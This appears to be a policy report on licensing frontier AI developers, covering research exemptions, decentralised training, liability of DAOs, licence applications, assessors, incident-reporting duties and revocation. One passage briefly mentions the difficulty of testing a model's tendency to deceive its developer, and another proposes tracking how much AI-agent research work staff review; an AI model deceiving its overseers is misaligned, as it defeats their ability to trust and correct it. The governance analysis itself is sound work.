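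The EU bases its research exemptions on the activity, not the type of institution. Article 2(6) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes models that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The aim is to respect the freedom of science, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

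Companies do scientific research too, so a developer might claim the first exemption for a powerful model that only its own staff use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, treats this as an open question but favours a narrow reading, under which the Act would cover a company's internal use of a model unless the company had built and used that model only for science. That seems right, because if using a model to design its successor counted as pure science, the exemption would cover some of the riskiest work a frontier developer does.

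The second exemption would not work for a licence, because a developer must have one before training starts. Even the EU sometimes regulates models before release. The European Commission (2025) treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run. It expects developers to estimate the compute before that run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they foresee passing 10^25 FLOP.

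### How far behind university models are

Apertus is probably the most ambitious model from a group of universities. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, by the rule of thumb used earlier for state laboratories' models.

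The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, develops the OLMo language models and publishes their training data and code as well as their weights. It trained the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on nearly 6 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1×10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is about 80 times as much as Apertus used and 450 times as much as OLMo 3 used. The gap between these two models and the largest models of late 2026 is probably wider.

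Neither project would need a licence under a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so neither would need an academic exemption. MIRI's proposed halt would ban both because they exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The two models also show that the existing exemptions would help little if universities did catch up. New York's exemption for universities would not cover the Allen Institute, which is not a university, or the Swiss universities, which are outside the state. Apertus would not qualify for an exemption limited to scientific research, because businesses may use it too, and its developers designed it with the EU's transparency rules in mind. The AI Act excuses open-source developers from supplying some documentation, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright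 policy, and that models with systemic risk get no exemption. Catching up would also be expensive. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about sixteen times as much compute as Apertus did, and renting the chips would cost about $140 million by the estimate given earlier.

A treaty could exempt training runs below a size threshold, whoever carries them out, and give universities no special exemption above it. Students and professors could still do almost everything they do now. A professor's model would be no safer than a company's with the same capabilities, and university networks are often easier to break into.

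### A thousand researchers and no company

BigScience was a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that released a model called BLOOM in July 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, and training it took about 4×10^23 FLOP. BigScience described itself as a research workshop and never became a legal entity. If BLOOM had needed a licence, at least three parties could have applied.

The French state sponsored the project by giving it several months on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, and could have stopped the run by withdrawing access. But public computing centres support hundreds of projects without managing them. If they were held responsible for every model trained on their machines, they would probably turn away unusual projects.

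Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started and coordinated the project and employed several of the engineers who ran the training. It also had a bank account, an address and a reputation to protect, so it would have been the natural licence holder.

Most of the contributors had no control over the training run. Someone who spent a few weekends checking the Basque text in the training data could not have known whether the weights were secure or done anything to secure them.

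The European Commission's guidelines are much the same. When a model is developed by or for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, depending on the contracts and the facts. A consortium can be a provider because the Act's definition includes any "other body" that develops a model, and that body need not be a company.

EleutherAI's history suggests that successful groups tend to incorporate even when no licensing rule requires it. It began in 2020 as a chat group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, and it trained a 20-billion-parameter model on chips lent by a cloud company. It became a non-profit in 2023, since a chat group cannot easily hire staff or accept large grants. A licensing authority could refuse applications from groups that had not formed a legal entity or named an existing one to take responsibility.

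Open-source projects can also spread work over time. One group publishes a model, another trains it further and a third continues from there. The law firm Freshfields explains that under the guidelines, a group that modifies a model becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ten unconnected groups could each add 30%, quadrupling the total compute without any of them becoming the provider. A treaty should count the total compute behind a model and require whoever takes it past the threshold to apply for a licence.

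### Training over the internet

According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), *decentralised training* can mean either a large company spreading a training run over several of its own data centres or a community pooling computers over the internet.

A company might spread a training run across several sites because it cannot get enough electricity at one. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the example of the difficulty of finding five gigawatts at a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run that uses ten gigawatts spread across about a dozen sites. Using several sites may complicate inspections, but one company still directs the run and would hold the licence.

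In the second case there may be no such company. The technical obstacle to decentralised training is communication. In ordinary training, many chips hold copies of the same model and work on different data. After every step, the chips combine the changes each has calculated, so the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre this can happen several times a second, but home and office connections are much too slow for it.

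Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo. It works as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and a different share of the data.
2. Each trains alone for up to 500 steps.
3. Each then sends the others the total change in its weights since the last exchange.
4. The software averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends everyone the new version.

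Suppose the model has 10 billion parameters and training takes 100,000 steps. At 32 bits (four bytes) per parameter, each participant uploads 40 gigabytes per exchange. Exchanging after every step would require each participant to upload 4 million gigabytes in total. Exchanging every 500 steps would require only 200 exchanges and 8,000 gigabytes, which is 99.8% less.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical upload speed for consumers. At that speed, the uploads alone would take almost 17 years with ordinary training and about 12 days with DiLoCo. Rounding each uploaded number to 8 bits would cut the DiLoCo time to about three days.

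With this method, the participants' copies of the model drift apart while they work alone, and averaging does not fully repair this. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. By an extrapolation it admits is naive, Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to perform equally well.

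Pluralis, one of several decentralised training start-ups, splits the model among participants so that each holds only some of its parameters. This lets people with small computers help train a large model. No participant needs a complete copy of the weights, which would make it hard to say who "possesses" the model during training.

### The largest runs so far

As of early 2026, these were among the largest models trained from scratch over the internet. The compute figure for Covenant-72B is an estimate based on the rule of thumb above.

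| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Who supplied the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6×10^22 FLOP | About 30 sponsors, with up to 14 clusters at once |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | At most 6×10^23 FLOP | Nous's Psyche network |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | Reportedly more than 70 participants, who could join and leave freely |

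Another Prime Intellect project, INTELLECT-2, had more participants but a narrower task. More than 800 machines generated answers that the company used to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. This kind of post-training works well over slow connections because the machines can generate answers with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date.

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs has recently grown fivefold a year. If decentralised runs kept growing at their rate since 2020, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP around the end of that year.

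Epoch AI thinks decentralised training techniques could support much larger runs, but is less sure that anyone will assemble enough computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could manage about 3×10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that fast growth might last another three to six years. It does not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

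The range is so wide because the two projects attract people for different reasons. Folding@home relied on goodwill, while Bitcoin pays its participants. Covenant AI's network also pays participants in cryptocurrency, so the higher figure is not absurd. But investors would have to believe that the resulting model could earn the money back, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download.

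For a licensing agreement, whether decentralised training can pass regulatory thresholds matters more than whether it can catch up with the frontier. A network only the size of Folding@home would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and inspectors would have no large data centre to find. Epoch AI similarly concludes that rules governments enforce through data centres may not reach models below a certain size.

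### Suing a group that is not a company

If a decentralised training network broke the rules, the authority would need somebody to hold responsible. The closest precedents come from cryptocurrency, where some founders tried to hand their businesses over to software and its users.

Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote on decisions using digital tokens. It ran a trading platform that had belonged to a company until 2021, when the company's two founders transferred control to the token holders. America's derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering trades that only a registered exchange may offer.

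The DAO had no office, so the regulator delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge also made the regulator serve the founders, who still held tokens. He accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose that can be sued in its own name under Californian law. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

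Moving the business into a DAO therefore did not put it outside the law. But nobody defended the DAO in court, so the court gave judgment by default without hearing the DAO's best arguments. A fine is also hard to collect from an association whose members are mostly anonymous.

A judge in California went further in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), letting a lawsuit proceed on the theory that another DAO was a general partnership and that several investment firms were partners in it. Each partner can be liable for all of a partnership's debts. This liability would make wealthy backers careful, but if applied to AI, it could also bankrupt a student who had lent one graphics card to a training run.

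*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) limited the US government's power to sanction software that nobody controls. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, because North Korean hackers used it. Part of the service consisted of blockchain programs that no one, including their developers, could change or switch off. An appeals court held that these programs were not property, since nobody could own them or keep others from using them, and that the Treasury therefore had no power to block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

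The judgment interprets one American sanctions law, which Congress could change. It also applies poorly to a training run, which stops when people withdraw their machines and usually has somebody choosing the data, updating the software and dealing with faults. Published weights are much more like Tornado Cash, because anyone with a copy can keep using them whatever the developer does. An authority would therefore have much more power over a decentralised model before its weights are published than after.

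New York's RAISE Act partly deals with the problem by defining a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert". California's SB 53 leaves the word undefined in its chapter on frontier developers. This could matter because, under both laws, a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. If 100 equal participants trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, each would have used 2×10^24. None would be a frontier developer alone, but the group could be one under New York's law.

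### Who should answer for a shared run

Both states' laws cover anyone who "initiated the training", which is a good starting point for deciding who needs a licence. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI are companies with staff, and each launched its own run. A frontier run with no leader is still hypothetical. The initiator also acts before the training begins, which is when a licence is needed. But an anonymous person could publish the software, start the run and disappear.

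The coordinator is whoever keeps the training run going by admitting participants, checking their updates and fixing the software. It can carry out more of the licence conditions than anyone else, such as pausing the run for a safety test. A treaty could require the initiator to apply for the licence and make the coordinator jointly responsible for meeting its conditions. If the coordinator's software were on a blockchain and no one could change it, the authority could refuse the licence because nobody could stop the run.

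Large contributors of computing power are the best fallback because their equipment can be found. If 10,000 equal participants wanted to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, each would need about three Nvidia H100s running at 40% of full speed. Matching a centralised run of that size would take about seventeen each, given Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for decentralised training, at a cost of over $500,000 per participant. Such participants are small data centres rather than hobbyists, and it is reasonable to ask them to check that a run is licensed before they join. They would also be just above the sixteen-chip limit in MIRI's draft, though participants willing to take a year could stay well below it.

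California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on suppliers of computing power, but CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. An agreement modelled on the newer laws would not bind participants in a decentralised training run if the coordinator was anonymous or in a country outside the agreement.

The host of the finished weights is easy to identify but gets involved only after the model has been trained. Under the EU's guidelines, a site that only stores a model for someone else does not become its provider. This protects sites that host huge numbers of models they cannot test. An authority could still require a host to remove an unlicensed frontier model. That would slow the model's spread, although anyone who had already downloaded it could share it by other means.

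Small contributors should not be liable unless they knew that the training run was illegal. Otherwise, the *Lido* theory could make every volunteer liable for a project that none of them controls.

### The cost to open research

Some universities have opposed even light rules. Field (2025) reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the RAISE Act, which may have reached more than two million people. Miller, an associate professor, argues in the opinion article *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law* that New York should protect open-source research and collaboration between universities and industry.

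This objection is weak against the RAISE Act, which exempts the state's universities and sets a threshold far above any model they are known to have trained. It is stronger against a treaty whose thresholds might fall as algorithms improve. A volunteer project would probably give up if faced with the months of paperwork that a large company can handle.

The public would lose something if the burden of licensing stopped non-profits from releasing open models. Because the Allen Institute publishes OLMo's data along with its weights, outsiders can trace the model's behaviour back to what it learned from, which they cannot do with the leading companies' models. Independent safety researchers and speakers of languages that companies neglect also rely heavily on open models. The authority could reduce the burden by charging non-profits no fee and helping them with security and testing.

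Most licensing proposals conflict with open publication because they require developers to stop anyone from stealing the weights, whereas an open project intends to give them away. Supporters of openness reply that publication lets more people find and fix a model's faults, and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. This argument is persuasive for a model like Apertus, but much less so for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The licensing authority should therefore decide on publication separately from training, after testers have examined the finished model. An open project might then get permission to train a model but not to release it, and many of its volunteers would see little point in taking part.

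## Applying for a licence and keeping it

Once an authority has identified the organisation behind a frontier model, it must decide what that organisation has to show to get a licence and what it has to do to keep it. Researchers and advocacy groups have written the most detailed proposals, but several laws already impose duties that could serve as licence conditions.

### Starting with a register

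A government that has never supervised frontier AI may not know what to ask an applicant. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) therefore proposes starting with a national register. Developers would disclose each model's size, how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, which tests they ran and what they know about the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Only the government would see the entries, and it could punish developers for false or incomplete ones.

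Businesses would also face penalties for buying access to an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that a recruit may legally work. Even a foreign developer would then have to register before selling to them. But the penalties apply only to purchases, so they would do little about a developer that used its best model only internally.

The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model until it had paid a fee and filed a disclosure statement, which it would renew every year. This is a register rather than a licence, because the statement covers owners, offices and contacts, and the bill gives officials no express power to reject it on safety grounds. The fine for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company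 that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

The Ban Superintelligence Act would require laboratories to get a government permit to work on "advanced" AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which laboratories get one, and that its secretary could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology developed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support the bill, but it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will.

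### What the applicant submits

An application for a developer licence would need at least six parts:

- A chart of the applicant's owners and affiliates, with documents to support it.
- The names of the people responsible for safety, including whoever can stop a training run.
- A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the developer can keep its risks acceptably low.
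- A security plan for the weights, the training code and the staff who can reach them.
- A forecast of large training runs, with their expected compute, location and dates.
- Proof that the applicant could pay for harm it caused.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for an American law, already offers a model for the second part. It would make every covered developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework, the document that explains how the company handles severe risks. Naming one person makes it harder for a company to blame a committee.

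Financial cover is harder to set. American reactor owners must carry $500 million of insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident. For rocket launches, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss that is reasonably likely and requires insurance for it, up to $500 million. Nobody can confidently estimate the equivalent loss for a frontier model, so a treaty would probably have to set a fixed sum. That would at least give an insurer a reason to examine the developer too.

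### What applying costs, and who can afford it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. They thought this would make AI more dangerous, because a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it.

A fixed licensing cost weighs more heavily on smaller developers. If holding a licence cost every developer $20 million a year, it would add 0.7% to the costs of a company that spends $3 billion and 10% to those of one that spends $200 million. The usual response is to exempt smaller developers. That protects most start-ups, but one that outgrew the exemption would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leading companies.

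The leading developers' support for regulation adds to the suspicion. CSIS notes that OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company endorsed compulsory outside reviews in 2026. A rule can be good even if a large company supports it, but legislators should look closely at any fee or deadline that such a company suggests.

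Approval can be very slow in other industries. NuScale, an American company, said it spent more than $500 million and two million working hours preparing an application for a small nuclear reactor. The NRC began its detailed review in 2017, finished the technical part in 2020 and certified the design in 2023. By then NuScale was seeking approval for a more powerful version. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. An AI developer that waited even one year for approval would have an outdated model.

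Banking gives some reason to doubt that licensing is the main barrier to newcomers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, more than 100 new banks opened in the United States in a typical year, but afterwards only about one did. Many people blamed tougher regulation. In 2016 the economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened anyway, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable. In frontier AI, the main barrier is probably the price of chips. A $20 million licence matters less to a company that must spend $140 million on a single training run of 10^26 FLOP.

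Nuclear and aircraft regulators mostly approve designs, which takes longer than checking an organisation. An AI authority could limit delays by licensing the developer once and then reviewing only what is new about each model. It could also scale its fees to the applicant's spending.

### Approving a model that does not exist yet

A developer needs permission before it starts training, when there is no model to test. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) deals with this by spreading the decision over several stages, adapted from the FAA's certification of aircraft types:

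1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's capabilities to grow, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
2. While the regulator monitors training, it draws up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
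4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that states the conditions of release and the safeguards the developer must maintain afterwards.

Salvador's scheme approves models one at a time. Under a developer licence, the organisation would qualify first and then seek authorisation for each large run, without having to prove each time that its security was adequate.

The forecast of capabilities is the most useful part of the application. Suppose a developer expects its model to solve 30% of the tasks in a hacking test halfway through training and 45% at the end. If the model solves 60% at the halfway point, the developer has misjudged it, and the authority should pause the run even if 60% is not dangerous. A developer might inflate its forecast to avoid a pause, but it would then have to justify safeguards for the more capable model it predicted.

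The list of requirements is the scheme's weak point. An aircraft wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect it to meet in service, and they can check this by bending a wing until it breaks. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model's tendency to deceive its developer. Salvador counts writing a complete list of requirements, and designing reliable experiments to test them, among the scheme's main challenges.

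The authority also needs a deadline for deciding on applications, and the law must specify what happens if it misses one. The American drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. If they did nothing, the company could sell it. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required officials to approve a drug before it could be sold. An AI treaty should also treat silence as a refusal, but it should require the authority to explain any delay publicly. Otherwise the authority could stop a developer by not answering.

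### How safe is safe enough

The House of Representatives bill requires outside assessors to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They must consider the size and likelihood of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the probability of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Experts disagree by at least that much about the risks of advanced AI, so the result would depend largely on which experts the assessor believed.

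This standard is worse in a treaty than in a national law. A leading developer's home country gets much of the benefit in profits and taxes, while other countries share the danger. Its licensing authority could apply the standard honestly and still approve a model that other countries would refuse.

Under a test of reasonable care, officials would compare one company's precautions with another's, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In September 2026 American senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). But if every developer is careless, comparing them can make carelessness look reasonable. ARI would guard against this by having the regulator set standards on its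 own judgement, informed but not limited by common industry practice.

For a first licence, the authority could focus on what it can check now. It could stage a mock theft of the weights, or order the developer to halt a test run and time how long that takes. It should demand stronger evidence for each later run as models become more capable. If experts could not agree whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer should wait, as ARI also proposes. This would delay some harmless models, but the burden of uncertainty would fall on the company that wanted to take the risk.

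### Who examines the developer

In a 2024 law review article, Neel Guha and colleagues doubted that governments had the technical expertise to make AI licensing or auditing work. Most people who understand how frontier models are trained work for the companies that train them, and a ministry pays far less. An authority that hires from these companies may also come to see the industry's interests as its own, which economists call regulatory capture.

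ARI would rely on government examiners from the start, backed by special hiring and pay powers. One team would test the models, while another would continuously supervise each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Examiners would assess whether a developer follows its own framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private firms might later help with the first question, but only the government would decide the second. ARI expects a shortage of examiners before a shortage of expertise.

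The FRONTIER Act would rely more on private assessors. The Commerce Department would license them, and each very large developer would choose and hire one. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. But the bill would protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, so victims could not recover damages from an assessor that was only negligent. ARI thinks assessors should not have this protection if the public depends on their work.

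Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator leaving too much to the company. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and it did not fully understand a new flight control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Salvador cites the FAA's excellent record as a reason to copy its approach. American airlines have indeed been very safe, but an AI regulator that copies the FAA should delegate less.

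ARI has some practical protections against capture. Developers would pay private assessors through a fund that the regulator administers, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Examiners would rotate and face limits on moving to the companies they had examined. Some good engineers would refuse a government job with such limits because it would keep them out of the industry later. A treaty could help smaller countries by letting them borrow examiners from an international pool, which would also make it harder for one company to win over all of its examiners.

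### Duties that could become licence conditions

Laws and bills already contain many of the conditions a licence would need. The table compares the duties they set out for the largest developers. The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU | US FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
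| Report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside review | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Same as California | Required by the code, with exceptions | Audit every year; very large developers also need an assessment at least every six months |
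| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, through a general EU directive | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation for each day it continues, or $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order to restrict a model |

According to CSIS, a developer that has signed the EU's code has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Thieves can send stolen weights across the world in an hour, so a treaty should probably apply the 24-hour limit to theft as well as to threats to life, and accept a rough first report.

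The fines differ far more than the duties. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. A year-long breach of the FRONTIER Act's reporting or audit duties could cost $365 million. Only the EU's fine rises automatically with the company's revenue. Licensing would also let the authority penalise a developer by stopping its work.

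Whistleblower protection is inexpensive and should be a condition of every licence, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has hidden a test result. CSIS calls its removal from New York's law a missed opportunity. Licence holders should also have to keep their records. American laws and bills generally require developers to keep them for as long as a model is in use plus five years, and the EU requires ten years.

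Some conditions would have to come mainly from elsewhere. The EU already expects notice of a large training run, but the American state laws do not. The strictest model for staff vetting comes from nuclear power. American plants must check the background of anyone who can enter sensitive areas without an escort, assess them psychologically and watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The EU's code includes background checks for people with access to unreleased model weights. A licence could require background checks too, but should limit them to people with that access, since other staff, such as accountants, do not need them. It should also forbid discrimination by nationality unless there is a real security reason.

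Inspectors need access to people and computers as well as documents. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. Those limits seem a fair way to protect secrets. If a six-monthly assessment found problems, the developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix them, and the assessor would have another seven days to judge whether the answer was good enough.

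### Models that never leave the company

Before selling access to a powerful model, a developer can use it for months, for example to write the code for the next one. Rules that apply only on release would not cover this use. A licence belongs to the organisation, so its conditions can apply wherever the organisation or an affiliate runs a model.

American lawmakers have started to address the risks of developers using their own models internally. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would also make developers report risks from internal use. The bill's outside assessments would cover internal use too.

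ARI would also require quarterly reports on how much of a company's research AI has taken over, and another report within four business days of any major change. The reports would include the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of their work that people check. If AI agents made 100,000 changes to a developer's code in three months and staff examined 2,000, the share checked would be 2%. If that share had fallen from 20% a year earlier, the authority would know where to look, though the fall would not prove that anything was wrong. These figures would be valuable to rivals, so ARI would keep most of them confidential.

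### Changing the conditions and renewing the licence

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is strong against a treaty that specifies particular tests, since dozens of governments might have to ratify every correction, but weaker against one that states only general duties, such as keeping weights secure, and leaves the details to a technical body.

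The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that cannot comply must report how its own rules differ. An AI agreement would need to be stricter about such differences, because weak security in one country could let the weights of a dangerous model leak to all the others.

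National law can still delay new standards. In 2006 an American appeals court held that decisions the parties to the ozone treaty made after ratification were not binding law in the United States. American officials would therefore have to turn new AI standards into domestic rules. The FRONTIER Act would give them 180 days to write the first minimum requirements for safety frameworks and require them to review those requirements every year. Putting technical details in each licence would be quicker, since the authority could amend the licence after hearing the developer's objections.

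Renewal is a natural time to apply new standards. A licence that lasted one or two years would let the authority review incidents, staff departures and past forecasts of capabilities without having to prove misconduct. A shorter term would leave officials little time for anything but renewals. To prevent a gradual decline in safety, ARI would also require developers to at least match the level of the previous cycle, though they could switch to cheaper methods that achieved it.

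### Limits in the American Constitution

The United States would have to fit all of this within its Constitution, which a treaty cannot override. Mark and Scher (2025) examine the main legal risks in *Governing AI R&D*. They think free speech law probably protects the algorithms that people write but not a model's weights. They rely mainly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which an academic challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing encryption software. A district court treated his code as speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal decision as not extending to code that only instructs a machine, which is closer to what weights do, but the case sets no binding precedent.

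Even if the courts protected model development, Mark and Scher expect that a licensing scheme with proper procedures would survive. They think a rule making AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, and few individual papers would meet that test. A licence should therefore control training runs and weights, but not ordinary scientific papers.

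The treaty would need a new statute to give an agency these powers, because American courts expect Congress to be explicit when it grants authority over a question this important. Mark and Scher worry more about delays after the statute passes, because agencies must usually publish a draft rule and consider comments, and AI may have changed by the time they finish.

The Supreme Court generally requires a warrant, or at least a chance to object before a neutral judge, when officials want to inspect a business. It has made exceptions for only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing. Congress could try to add frontier AI to these exceptions, but it would be safer to provide for quick warrants and have a judge available at short notice.

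Developers also have a right to fair procedure before the government takes away something the law entitles them to. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define that entitlement and say when it begins. If it began only when the authority issued a licence, officials would generally owe more procedure to a licence holder than to a first-time applicant.

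## Suspending or revoking a licence

A developer that qualified for a licence may no longer qualify two years later, so the authority needs the power to withdraw it. Withdrawing a licence does more damage than refusing one, because by then the developer may have millions of customers and a model that someone must still guard. American law therefore normally requires an agency to give the licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem first. The agency can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully or public safety requires immediate action.

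### Two lists of grounds

Section 50.100 of the American reactor regulations lets the NRC revoke, suspend or change a licence in four situations:

- The holder made a material false statement in its application or in a later statement the rules required.
- The NRC learns something that would have justified refusing the licence originally.
- The holder does not build or run the plant as the licence requires.
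- The holder breaks the law, a regulation or an order.

The second ground would suit AI because it does not depend on misconduct. A developer's test environment might hold this year's models securely but not next year's. The developer would then have broken no rule, but it would not get a licence if it applied again.

A company can also make a false statement innocently. In a 1970s case about a geological fault under a reactor site in Virginia, the NRC decided that a statement could be false and material even if the company believed it, and that omitting an important fact could count as a false statement. An appeals court agreed in 1978. An AI authority could apply the same rule to facts, such as the number of past security breaches, but should not apply it to forecasts of a model's abilities, which will often be wrong even when made in good faith.

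The seabed rules protect the company much better. Under Article 18 of Annex III to the law of the sea convention, the International Seabed Authority can suspend or end a contract only if the contractor has ignored warnings and committed serious, persistent and wilful violations of fundamental terms, or if it has disobeyed a final court ruling. Lesser violations bring a fine in proportion to their seriousness.

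A mining company wants its licence to be this secure before it pays for ships and machinery, and investors in AI would want the same. But under the seabed test, a developer that carelessly let thieves copy its best model would keep its licence, because a single mistake is neither persistent nor wilful. A treaty could allow suspension, which is temporary, on the nuclear grounds and require something closer to the seabed test for revocation.

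The agreement should also allow a licence to be suspended or revoked if control of the developer changes without the authority's consent or the developer refuses an inspection. The penalty for refusing has to be severe, because a developer with something serious to hide would accept a light one.

### From a warning to revocation

Most breaches will not justify stopping a company's work, so the authority needs several lesser penalties.

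| Step | When it would fit | What happens to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A late report or a small fault | It must correct the problem by a set date |
| Fine | Careless or repeated breaches | It pays, but its work continues |
| Restriction | One activity is dangerous | It stops that activity only |
| Suspension | Loss of control over models or weights, an unapproved change of control, a refused inspection | It stops all frontier training until the authority is satisfied |
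| Revocation | Deliberate deception, or wilful breaches that continue after warnings | It loses the right to develop frontier models |

The authority should be able to start at any of these steps. For example, it should not have to begin with a warning letter when a developer has just lost control of a dangerous model's weights.

Suspension can cost a developer far more than the fines in current laws. A developer that rents 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each pays $4.8 million a day, even when it isn't allowed to train models. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about five hours of that rent. The developer could use some of the chips to serve customers during the suspension, but its rivals would still be improving their models.

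In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner, which kept its licence throughout, replaced managers and retrained staff, and the NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

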